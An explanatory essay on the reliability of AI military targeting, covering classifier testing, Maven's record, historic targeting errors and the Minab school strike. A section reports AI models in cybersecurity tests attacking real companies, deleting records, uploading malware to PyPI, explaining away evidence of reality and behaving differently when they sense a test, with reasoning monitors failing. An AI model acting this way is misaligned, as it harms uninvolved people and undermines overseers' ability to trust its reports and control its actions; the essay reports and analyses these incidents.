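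AI systems also have the ordinary vulnerabilities of any computer system. A classifier runs on a computer with an operating system, passwords and network connections. Before it receives a picture, other software has to open the image file, and eight of the 21 bugs in Anthropic's experiment were in a library that reads and writes such files. An intruder can change the classifier's output or replace the model, and so may not need an adversarial input.

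Intrusion can also make an adversarial attack possible. Woo and Lee assume an attacker who knows the detector's design and all its settings, which for a secret military model would probably require stealing the file. Amoroso and colleagues mention that attackers can also query a trained model to extract information about its training data, then use it to fool the model. Ordinary computer security measures, such as controlling who can copy a model or send it many queries, therefore make adversarial inputs harder to design.

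## Whether the failures can be predicted, tested for and contained

Weapons also go wrong without enemy interference, and armed forces try to estimate in advance how often. For conventional munitions, they usually state the *dud rate*, which is the share that fail to explode, and the *circular error probable* (CEP), which is the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half of the shots land.

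Engineers can estimate how far outside the circle the other half land. If misses follow a bell curve in each direction, the share of shots that land more than a distance *d* from the aim point is (1/2) raised to the power (*d*/CEP)². With a CEP of 10 meters, one shot in 16 lands more than 20 meters away and one in 512 more than 30 meters away. A planner who knows that a bus stop is 30 meters from a launcher can use this to estimate the risk to the people waiting there. The formula leaves out rare faults such as a jammed fin, which can send a missile much farther off course.

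Neither number covers the choice of aim point, so a classifier needs different ones, including the share of launchers it finds and the share of other objects it wrongly labels as launchers. A commander can't work out from these rates alone what share of the labels are correct, because that also depends on what is in the area. Suppose a classifier finds 90 percent of launchers and mislabels 1 percent of buses. In an area with 100 launchers and 100 buses, it produces 90 correct labels and one wrong one. In an area with 10 launchers and 2,000 buses, the same error rates produce nine correct labels and 20 wrong ones, so most of the objects it labels as launchers are buses.

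### What a clean test record proves

If a weapon's true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it passes them all, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. With any higher failure rate, it would pass every test less than one time in 20. For large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3.

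Ten tests without a failure show very little, because a weapon that fails a quarter of the time would still pass all ten more than one time in 20. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests with no failures, or about 4,700 if one test fails.

No military fires 3,000 cruise missiles to measure how often they fail, so engineers test the parts separately, calculate how faults in them would combine, and fill the gaps with simulations. Engineers cannot divide a trained image classifier into parts with known failure rates and add them up, so they depend almost entirely on test pictures. A computer can run the classifier on 3,000 of these in minutes.

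Those pictures also have to be independent, and pictures from a drone often aren't. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix 2026), Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the Maven program, describes its first use in Somalia. The algorithms examined each frame of video separately, so labels flickered on and off, and analysts soon stopped using them. Frames from one video can therefore produce different answers, but they still share the same light, camera and landscape. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on 30 videos of 100 frames each. If the classifier gets every frame of a video right or every frame wrong, the testers have 30 trials, not 3,000, and the upper bound on its error rate is about 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

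### Tests in one place, war in another

The bound also assumes that the tests resemble the weapon's actual use. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on 3,000 independent pictures taken in clear weather, and an army then uses it in a country where one picture in five is taken in falling snow. If the classifier always fails in snow, its overall error rate in that country will be at least 20 percent, and the clear-weather tests provide no evidence against this.

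Distribution shift can make any weapon's test results unreliable. A fuze that works on a hard test range may fail in deep mud, and a satellite-guided bomb may miss when someone jams its signal. But a fuze, like a simple heat seeker, responds to a few physical quantities that its designers can list and test at the extremes.

Nobody has such a list for a classifier. Testers can vary the obvious things, such as light, season, altitude and camera, but ten features with five settings each produce almost 10 million combinations. Testing each one 3,000 times would take about 29 billion pictures. Most of the combinations probably don't matter, but the testers don't know which ones do.

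A machine-learning model rarely becomes useless as soon as conditions differ from its training data, so a commander needs to know how much worse it gets. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research center at the US Military Academy at West Point, usefully warns that machine-learning algorithms identify patterns reliably only in conditions consistent with their training, but this is too absolute.

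A model's accuracy may fall without a drop in the confidence it reports. Many classifiers divide 100 percent among the categories they were trained on and report each share as the confidence for that label. If a classifier was trained only on buses, trucks and launchers and the picture shows a combine harvester, it still has to divide the 100 percent among those three. Developers can adjust the percentages so that labels with 90 percent confidence are right nine times out of ten, but only by using pictures they already have. The model calculates its confidence from the same learned settings as the label, so unfamiliar conditions can distort both.

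In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence, according to Military Times. An officer who trusted that figure would have expected 10 errors in 100 labels and got about 75. The general who described the program blamed the training data, not the algorithm, so the failure may have been avoidable. But an officer looking at the screen would have had no way to know about the training data.

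### Snow, spray and new terrain

There are few published measurements of how military models perform in changed conditions. *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022) reports such measurements for a civilian task, using a drone to find people in snow. The researchers tested two networks on pictures with and without digitally added falling snow.

| Network | Errors without falling snow | Errors with falling snow |
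|---|---|---|
| Basic convolutional network | 26.9 percent | 41.8 percent |
| ResNet, a deeper design | 5.7 percent | 10.3 percent |

The better network stayed fairly accurate, which counts against the idea that models stop working outside familiar conditions. But its error rate rose by about 80 percent, so anyone who relied on the result without falling snow would have badly underestimated its errors. Snow also hides people from human searchers, so part of the increase may come from worse pictures rather than from anything peculiar to trained models, though the figures don't show how much.

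The war in Ukraine provides a military example, though without such exact numbers. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says Maven's algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. American forces collected more satellite images, asked technology companies for better algorithms and had the models retrained overnight. The long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv supplied new training examples. By May, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing the locations of possible targets to Ukraine, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026).

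The failure was predictable in outline, since people could foresee without a theory of neural networks that a war in Ukraine might involve snow and tanks. Engineers reduced it within months. They could do so because people were checking the results and targets kept appearing. Engineers would not have had months to correct an autonomous weapon that misread its first tanks.

Changing the sensor can also cause failures. The Pentagon took Maven algorithms that had been used to find objects such as tanks in satellite images and adapted them to help drones recognize Chinese warships. In demonstrations the algorithms sometimes recognized a Chinese destroyer, but Manson told Hendrix that ocean spray on the lens of a small drone boat could make an algorithm lose track of a ship. Manson attributes much of the project's difficulty to late deliveries and to fitting the software to drones from different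 manufacturers, so flaws in the models don't explain all of its disappointing results.

Early results could be poor even where the models were in use. In Somalia, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, Kraus reports. Yet during one raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. The software and the screeners made partly different mistakes, which is a reason to use both. An overall error rate would not show this difference.

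### How old is Maven's 60 percent?

Weeks after the strike on the school in Minab, Military Times wrote that Maven could identify objects with roughly 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. The article used the present tense but credited the numbers to Pentagon data that Bloomberg had published in 2024.

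*NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent article from April 2024, gives the same figures for the narrower task of identifying a tank. Soldiers could do this correctly 84 percent of the time, while Maven was closer to 60 percent and fell to 30 percent in snow. By March 2026, the figures were being reported for identifying "objects", and the snow figure for bad conditions in general.

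The original test therefore took place no later than April 2024, almost two years before the war in Iran. It probably involved the 18th Airborne Corps, which began testing Maven for targeting in 2020 and gave Manson a demonstration around 2023 for a magazine article. Neither news story gives the date of the test or the number of pictures. The number matters because a score of 60 percent on 100 pictures would be consistent with a true accuracy of about 50 to 70 percent.

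The figure also seems to measure how often Maven recognized a tank, not how often it labeled something else as a tank. A system that finds 60 percent of tanks could mislabel hundreds of buses or hardly any. If it mislabeled hardly any, it would miss many targets but cause few wrong strikes. Because the published comparison doesn't report how well soldiers did in snow, it does not show how much of the drop was specific to the software.

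Maven has changed a great deal since then. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) distinguishes the models that recognize objects from the Maven Smart System, the platform that displays their results and helps people plan strikes. It says the platform's performance has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024. Its main evidence from those exercises concerns productivity: a targeting team of about 20 people matched one that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That result is impressive, but it is not a new accuracy figure.

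The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces the models that analyze imagery, has created a scheme to judge their accuracy, reliability and security. When MeriTalk reported on the scheme, the agency had accredited two models, including one in Maven. Accreditation is better evidence than a sales demonstration, but a commander operating in snow would still need to know how well the model works in those conditions. The old 60 percent figure is poor evidence of what Maven can do now, and no newer figure is public.

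### When copies fail together

An average error rate doesn't show whether weapons fail separately or together, as with the 1,000 missiles in the earlier example. The *variance*, which measures how much the number of errors differs from raid to raid, does. Suppose an army fires 100 weapons in a raid and each has a 1 percent chance of hitting the wrong object. The expected number of errors is 100 × 0.01 = 1 whether the weapons fail separately or together, but the variance can be a hundred times larger if they fail together.

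For *n* weapons with an error probability *p* each, and a correlation *r* between the errors of any two of them, the variance is:

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

The part before the square brackets is the variance if the weapons fail independently. The part inside the brackets accounts for each weapon's tendency to fail along with the other *n* − 1.

| Correlation *r* | Variance | What happens in the raids |
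|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.99 | 37 percent have no errors, and about one in 300 has five or more |
| 0.1 | 10.8 | The average is still one error, but large clusters are more likely |
| 1 (fully correlated) | 99 | 99 percent have no errors, and 1 percent have 100 |

Copies of a model give the same answer to the same picture, but 100 weapons in a raid see 100 different pictures, so their errors are normally between independent and fully correlated. Suppose the army might meet 100 equally likely kinds of conditions, and every weapon in a raid meets the same one. The model never errs in 98 of them and errs half the time in the other two. The average error rate is still 1 percent, but the correlation is about 0.49 and the variance in the number of wrong strikes per raid is 49.5. The army should expect about 50 wrong strikes in one raid out of 50.

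Testing one weapon at a time in randomly chosen conditions would correctly estimate the average error rate at 1 percent, but it would not show that the errors cluster in certain conditions. To find these clusters, testers have to compare error rates between conditions. Distribution shift, a change from the conditions in the training data, is also more dangerous in a large fleet because unfamiliar weather affects every weapon at once.

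This mathematics does not depend on AI. When the F-22s crossed the international date line, their errors were almost fully correlated because each aircraft ran the same code and met the same condition. No number of test flights on one side of the line would have revealed the flaw.

A much simpler device caused an actual wrong strike in Afghanistan in 2001, according to Manson's account in Hendrix. US forces were using it to call in an attack when its battery ran out. When it came back on, its coordinates had reset from the enemy's position to its own, and the missile hit the Americans. Any identical device would presumably have done the same after losing power. Someone who knew about the reset could have predicted the error exactly, but the people using the device evidently didn't know about it.

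A flaw in conventional software can therefore spread as far as one in a trained model. The two kinds of flaw differ more in how precisely people can describe them afterwards. Given the description "fails when crossing the date line", a tester knows what to simulate and a pilot knows what to avoid, and one simulated crossing would have exposed the problem. "Sometimes mistakes buses for launchers in snow" doesn't specify which buses or how much snow, so neither of them can be sure what to test or avoid.

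### Keeping the errors small

A military that cannot predict every error can still limit where errors happen. Manson says American planners expect to accept more risk from AI at sea than in a city, because a missed shot at sea usually hits water. In the scenario she describes to Bateman, commanders would wait until civilian ships had time to leave a section of ocean, then treat everything in it as hostile. The model would be no more accurate there, but fewer civilians would be present when it was wrong.

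This depends on civilian ships leaving and on the model not attacking its own side. It also helps little in a war where the targets are in towns.

The army could also use two different models, so that a flaw in one does not affect every weapon. This lowers *r* in the formula. But two models trained on the same pictures may make the same mistakes, so the army would have to measure how often they fail together before relying on the second model.

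Retraining can quickly remove a flaw from every copy, as in Ukraine. But it also produces a new model, and strictly speaking, the 3,000 clean tests were done on the old one. Engineers can run the same pictures again, but if they keep adjusting the model until it passes, the pictures stop being a fair test. They then need new pictures, preferably from conditions nobody has tried yet. Conventional missiles with regular software updates have this problem too, unlike those that go unchanged for ten years.

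### Fewer people to do the testing

Computer time is cheap, but testing also takes people to choose the conditions, gather realistic data and notice what is missing. The Pentagon now has fewer people overseeing this work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its test office, DOT&E, to drop functions the law does not require and to cut its civilian staff. He called those functions redundant and estimated the changes would save $300 million a year.

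The order cut the office from 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, shows that the number had risen to 45 by January 2026. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. That is about two programs per position before the cuts and nearly four afterwards, although some staff do other work.

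The Pentagon canceled or merged some of the programs removed from the list, so not every removal means that a weapon lost needed scrutiny. GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. One gap was in electronic warfare, which matters for any weapon that an enemy might jam. Staff told the auditors that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

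New kinds of weapon may get the least attention. The Pentagon has a fast-track route, the "middle tier of acquisition", that skips some of the usual steps. According to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026), the test office was overseeing 15 of about 110 active programs on this route as of February 2026. The other programs lack this independent check, but the armed services still run their own tests and may have tested them.

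In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) made 13 recommendations for revising the Pentagon's testing policy. It called for repeated rounds of testing, continuing input from the people who will use a weapon, and greater use of "digital twins", detailed computer simulations of a particular system. Repeated testing would especially suit trained models because developers update them often. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. But repeated testing requires more testers, and the Pentagon's test office has lost most of its positions.

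### Wrong targets in a cybersecurity test

Even a well-staffed office might struggle to test models that reason about their situation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The incidents involved no weapons, but the models attacked targets that nobody meant them to attack.

In each test, a model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The prompts did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack, and they described it as having no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. So the incidents began with an ordinary human error, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented them.

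One model, Claude Opus 4.7, found a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It correctly identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the company's systems. It almost never reconsidered this, and went on to download user data in bulk and delete records. The model attacked the same company in four separate runs, so its copies shared the error. A person might also confuse two organizations with the same name, though a careful one would probably ask before deleting anything.

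Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public site from which most Python programs are installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic later showed pieces of that evidence to other copies of the model, without the rest of the history, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model could apparently interpret the evidence, but did so badly while pursuing the task. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

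Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, took the models' written reasoning largely at face value and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures by models that mistook real targets for simulated ones. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. A model's account of why it chose a target may be as unreliable as its stated confidence. It can also mislead other safeguards. A monitoring program that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, did reliably catch such behavior.

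Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehavior this severe. They had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. When Anthropic recreated that kind of exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Yet a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found only these four incidents. The average rate was extremely low because the dangerous condition was rare, as crossing the date line was for the F-22s.

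These incidents are imperfect evidence about military targeting. The models had been told to carry out cyberattacks and were running without the usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, and says the incidents were more severe than earlier ones but not a new kind of misalignment (behavior that departs from what the developers intend).

A language model can respond to signs that it is being tested, a problem that does not arise with a fuze. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in about 30 percent of the recreated exercises, but only after their output described the environment as simulated. That description was correct, so Anthropic could not tell how often the models would do the same on the real internet.

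## Three targeting errors before modern AI: USS Vincennes, the Belgrade embassy and Patriot

People can also hold on to a mistaken belief despite seeing evidence against it. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In 1999 an American bomber accurately hit the wrong building in Belgrade, and in 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down one British and one American aircraft. None of these cases involved a trained model, so they help show which problems now associated with AI can occur without it.

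### A climbing airliner and reports of a dive

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that tracks many aircraft at once by radar and displays their course, speed and altitude. Aegis did not identify aircraft types, so the crew had to work out what each aircraft was.

The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. It flew toward the ship and did not answer radio warnings. The crew knew that Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the airport. Then an operator picked up a military identification code that the crew associated with F-14s and reported an F-14.

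Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had pointed his identification equipment at the airport as the airliner took off. The equipment did not follow the plane automatically, so it kept receiving signals from the airport for almost 90 seconds. The airliner sent only a civilian code.

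The crew also got the plane's altitude wrong. The ship's recordings show the plane climbing steadily from takeoff until the missiles hit, but several crew members remembered it descending.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude in the Aegis recording | What a crew member remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nautical miles | 10,000 feet | Decreasing altitude |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
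| 10 nautical miles (missile launch) | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain the difference. He concluded that the crew member who relayed information about aircraft had probably made the data fit what he expected, without realizing it. The report's term for this is "scenario fulfillment". The man was convinced that an F-14 was attacking. He repeated his warnings whenever the ship's internal circuit was free, and was yelling by the end. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed the warnings on without checking the readout on his own console, which would have shown the plane climbing.

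Fogarty also suggested simpler explanations. The crew member may have read out the plane's distance, which was falling, and others may have taken it for the altitude. The plane was actually at 7,800 feet 33 seconds after a missile hit it, so some witnesses may have remembered a number they saw only then. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the investigation had not satisfactorily reconciled the crew's reports with the data.

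A later explanation concerns how Aegis numbered aircraft. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, but its computer then adopted 4131, the number a nearby American ship, the Sides, had given the same plane. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the computer reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. When the captain asked about 4474, he was told, correctly, that it was descending at 450 knots, but the number now referred to the jet.

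Fogarty's timeline partly supports this account. About two minutes before the launch, an operator briefly called up number 4474, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported that its target had been flying at 445 knots, but the airliner's speed was about 385 knots. The change of number does not explain, however, why other crew members remembered low altitudes from their own screens.

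Better design might have prevented either mistake. Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that Aegis should have alerted operators when it changed a track number. Aegis also had no indicator of whether a plane was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. Ding counts more than 70 references to the captain in the official report and none to RCA.

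It is unclear how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who led the US command for the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that this report alone settled the decision, because the plane was still approaching without answering and the captain had less than five minutes. But Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from Aegis.

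So the crew of the Vincennes might have done better to trust Aegis more. The captain of the Sides, however, trusted it too much. He correctly took the plane for an airliner but did not tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that its crew had better information from Aegis than he had.

### A precise strike on the wrong building

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that bought and supplied military equipment. The headquarters stood about 300 yards from the embassy and was the only target the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) nominated in the 11-week campaign, according to *CIA Picked One NATO Target, Led To Embassy Hit* (Zakaria, 1999).

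The CIA's director, George Tenet, explained the mistake to Congress in his *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). An intelligence officer had the intended target's street address but not its position on a map. He estimated the position by comparing addresses on one street with those on another, a method soldiers learn for finding their way on land.

The method works only if numbering on the two streets follows the same pattern. Even if number 20 on one street stands opposite number 20 on the next, the two number 2s may be hundreds of yards apart if one street has larger plots or starts farther along. Tenet said the method gives only an approximate location and that nobody should use it to aim bombs.

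The bombs went where the planners sent them. Random error would almost never make a bomb with a circular error probable of 10 meters miss by 300 yards, so more accurate guidance would not have helped.

Reviewers should have discovered that an embassy stood at those coordinates, but the military and intelligence databases still listed the Chinese embassy's address from before its move in 1996. American officials had visited the new building, and some intelligence employees knew where it was, but nobody had entered the new address in the databases. Checking several databases was no better than checking one, because they all contained the same outdated address. Satellite images showed no flag or other sign that the building was an embassy.

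The later checks therefore did little to catch the error. Reviewers could confirm that the agency was a suitable target and estimate the damage, but they took its location from the officer who had got it wrong. One analyst raised concerns before the strike, but the CIA's inspector general found that they went unheeded, the New York Times reported.

Many Chinese officials suspected that the attack was deliberate. Tenet said the investigation had found that no one knowingly targeted the embassy (Los Angeles Times, *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast*, 1999). The case counts as a targeting error only if that finding is correct.

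### Patriot and the rule that fitted a friendly plane

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army used Patriot mainly against ballistic missiles. Patriot crews could also fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On 23 March, local time, a crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men on board. The system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile.

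The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), traced this classification to criteria in Patriot's computer. The criteria were very broad because they covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world. When the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met them. The investigators thought narrower criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, would have been better.

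The Tornado should have been identifiable through *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a system that sends a signal to an aircraft, whose transponder replies with a code. The Tornado's transponder did not reply, most likely because it had lost power, and the crew had no cockpit warning of the fault. The Patriot battery (the unit that operates the radar and launchers) had also not loaded the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The investigators counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though the codes might not have helped if the transponder had no power at all.

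The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed, but they had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust Patriot. They also knew little about the surrounding airspace, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The second shootdown happened about ten days later. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby while the rest of the system stayed in automatic mode, apparently to allow time to recheck targets before firing.

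Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as a launcher became ready. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

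Ding explains that several Patriot radars could create these "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. He considers this flaw relatively hard to discover in advance. By contrast, testers already knew that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army had not fixed the problem or told operators about it in training.

### Why the crews trusted the machine

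Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an older American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything approaching would have been an enemy warhead. Patriot's crews worked in much more crowded skies, and the automatic mode gave them few chances to influence the decision to fire. Hawley describes the mode's rules as "brittle" in unusual or ambiguous situations.

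Hawley had warned about this in a 1992 paper, but the Army was impressed by Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War and used its automatic mode more. It also gave operators less training and relied on less experienced crews. Before the 2003 war, training was largely rote drills. Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively, and that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

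Better training would not fully solve the problem, because people are poor at watching a machine that rarely goes wrong. An Army general described the job to Hawley's organization as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who seldom do a task themselves also get worse at it, so they are least prepared when they have to take over.

Psychologists were studying this behavior in civilian settings before the Patriot accidents. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term *automation bias* for it in the 1990s and studied it in simulated cockpits. They distinguished two kinds of error, missing a problem because the machine did not report it and following the machine's advice despite contrary evidence.

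The Patriot crew's decision to shoot down the Tornado differed from both. The crew followed a false warning but had little evidence against it, so "bias" may be too harsh a word. Their commanders had taught them to trust the system and had not given them the means to check it.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF system had performed "very poorly", as it often had in training exercises, and that air defense units shared too little information. It recommended more operator control and better displays, software and training.

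The board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to this war. Patriot fired at nine enemy missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the system had mistaken only one flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would have reported about eight false missiles, almost as many as the real ones. The same false-alarm rate would have mattered much less in a war with hundreds of missiles and few friendly aircraft.

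Hawley still supports automatic operation against a large missile attack, when people might be too slow to respond. He wants operators to learn when to trust the system, which takes more experience than the Army usually gives them. The Army improved its training after 2003, but in 2017 he reported that similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software.

### Applying the five tests

Few of the causes in these cases were malfunctions in the sense of a broken part.

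| Error | Malfunction | Bad or missing data | Human misreading | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | None found in Aegis | A military code, probably from another aircraft | The crew reported a climbing plane as descending | No indicator of climb or descent, and no alert when track numbers changed |
| Belgrade embassy | None | The embassy's old address in the databases | An officer treated an estimate as an exact location | Reviews that relied on the same databases |
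| Tornado | Probably a transponder without power | IFF codes missing from the battery | The Patriot crew took the plane for a missile | Overly broad criteria, and a cockpit that did not show the fault |
| F/A-18 | No broken part identified | A false missile track | An officer did not realize that his order would cause a launch | An automatic mode that fired once a launcher was ready |

The Tornado case comes closest to a classifier's mistake, because a computer labeled a friendly plane as a missile and the crew acted on the label. But investigators could read the criteria the computer used, see why the plane met them and propose narrower ones. When a trained model mistakes buses for launchers, engineers have no such rule to correct.

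Of the errors in these cases, the Vincennes crew's is the hardest to trace to a rule. Investigators had the ship's recordings and could question the crew, but they could not establish why several people believed the plane was descending. This supports the view that opaque misclassification is not new. However, none of these cases involved a machine that was opaque in the same way. Patriot's automatic mode was opaque to the crews who used it, but its engineers could work out why it fired.

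*Can anyone foresee it?* Someone knew about the particular weakness before several of these errors. Jaffe had asked for an altitude indicator, American officials had visited the new embassy, and testers had seen Patriot mistake aircraft for missiles. People failed to pass on or use this knowledge, so these cases don't show that the errors were inherently unpredictable. The ghost tracks were harder to foresee, but even they had a physical explanation that engineers could investigate.

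The three errors differed in how far they could spread. The mistaken belief on the Vincennes did not affect the crew of the Sides, some of whom thought they were watching a flight of Muslim pilgrims. The outdated address in Belgrade was in every database that reviewers used, so it could have misled any number of them. Up to 62 Patriot batteries took part in the war in Iraq, and any running the same missile criteria could have misidentified a plane on a similar descent, although only one is known to have done so. The Belgrade and Patriot cases show that common-cause failures were possible without machine learning.

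In each case a person could in principle have stopped the attack, but the approval process had no effective independent check. The adviser on the Vincennes needed only to look at his console, and the reviewers of the 1999 Belgrade strike needed only to ask someone who had visited the embassy. The Patriot crew had a harder task, with a minute to decide and up to 50 tracks to monitor, as FlightGlobal reported. An AI targeting aid can worsen the problem of weak checks, which predates modern AI.

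Deciding whether someone could be held responsible was difficult even when the causes could be traced. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action over Iran Air 655. Crist issued a letter of censure to the captain's adviser, but the secretary of defense had it withdrawn. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

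These cases also did not involve large target lists produced at great speed. The Vincennes and Patriot crews had to decide quickly, but about one apparent attacker at a time. In the Belgrade case, the CIA nominated only one target in 11 weeks, and it still passed every review with the wrong location. In the war in Iran, by contrast, the United States reportedly had more than 1,000 targets on the first day alone.

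## Human approval of AI-recommended targets: Minab and the record of Maven

On that first day, 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and grounds of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The target had passed through both the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled platform, and a chain of human reviewers. The strike is the deadliest known case in which people failed to catch an error in a target list that software had helped to build.

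Reports of the death toll differ. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation from September carried by the Los Angeles Times, gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives at least 168, and Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175. An earlier Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), gives nearly 200 dead, including about 120 children.

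### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. Military Times reports that Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall between the school and the compound appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016. Commercial images show the school fully separated from the base by 2017, and with brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings by 2018. The school also had its own website, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

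At least one American analyst noticed the changes and noted them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official database that planners use to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in the following years without updating the database. The New York Times separately reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery. If so, the images dated from about 2019, when commercial images already showed the play markings. Either the officials' images were older or less detailed than the commercial ones, or nobody looked at them closely.

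The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual updates. Its replacement is years behind schedule. A Pentagon targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 still treats MIDB as the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. One outdated entry can therefore put a school on a target list and keep it off the no-strike list. Before the 1999 Belgrade strike, reviewers had also compared databases that contained the same outdated address.

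Intelligence officials knew that such records went out of date. In the mid-2010s, some of the targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies set out to update their outdated data on several thousand targets there, and updating the data on the critical ones took more than a year.

### The checks before the strike

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, which left less time to finalize targets. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, wanted strikes that would paralyze Iran's military before it could respond, and Revolutionary Guard naval sites ranked high. Planners loaded the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

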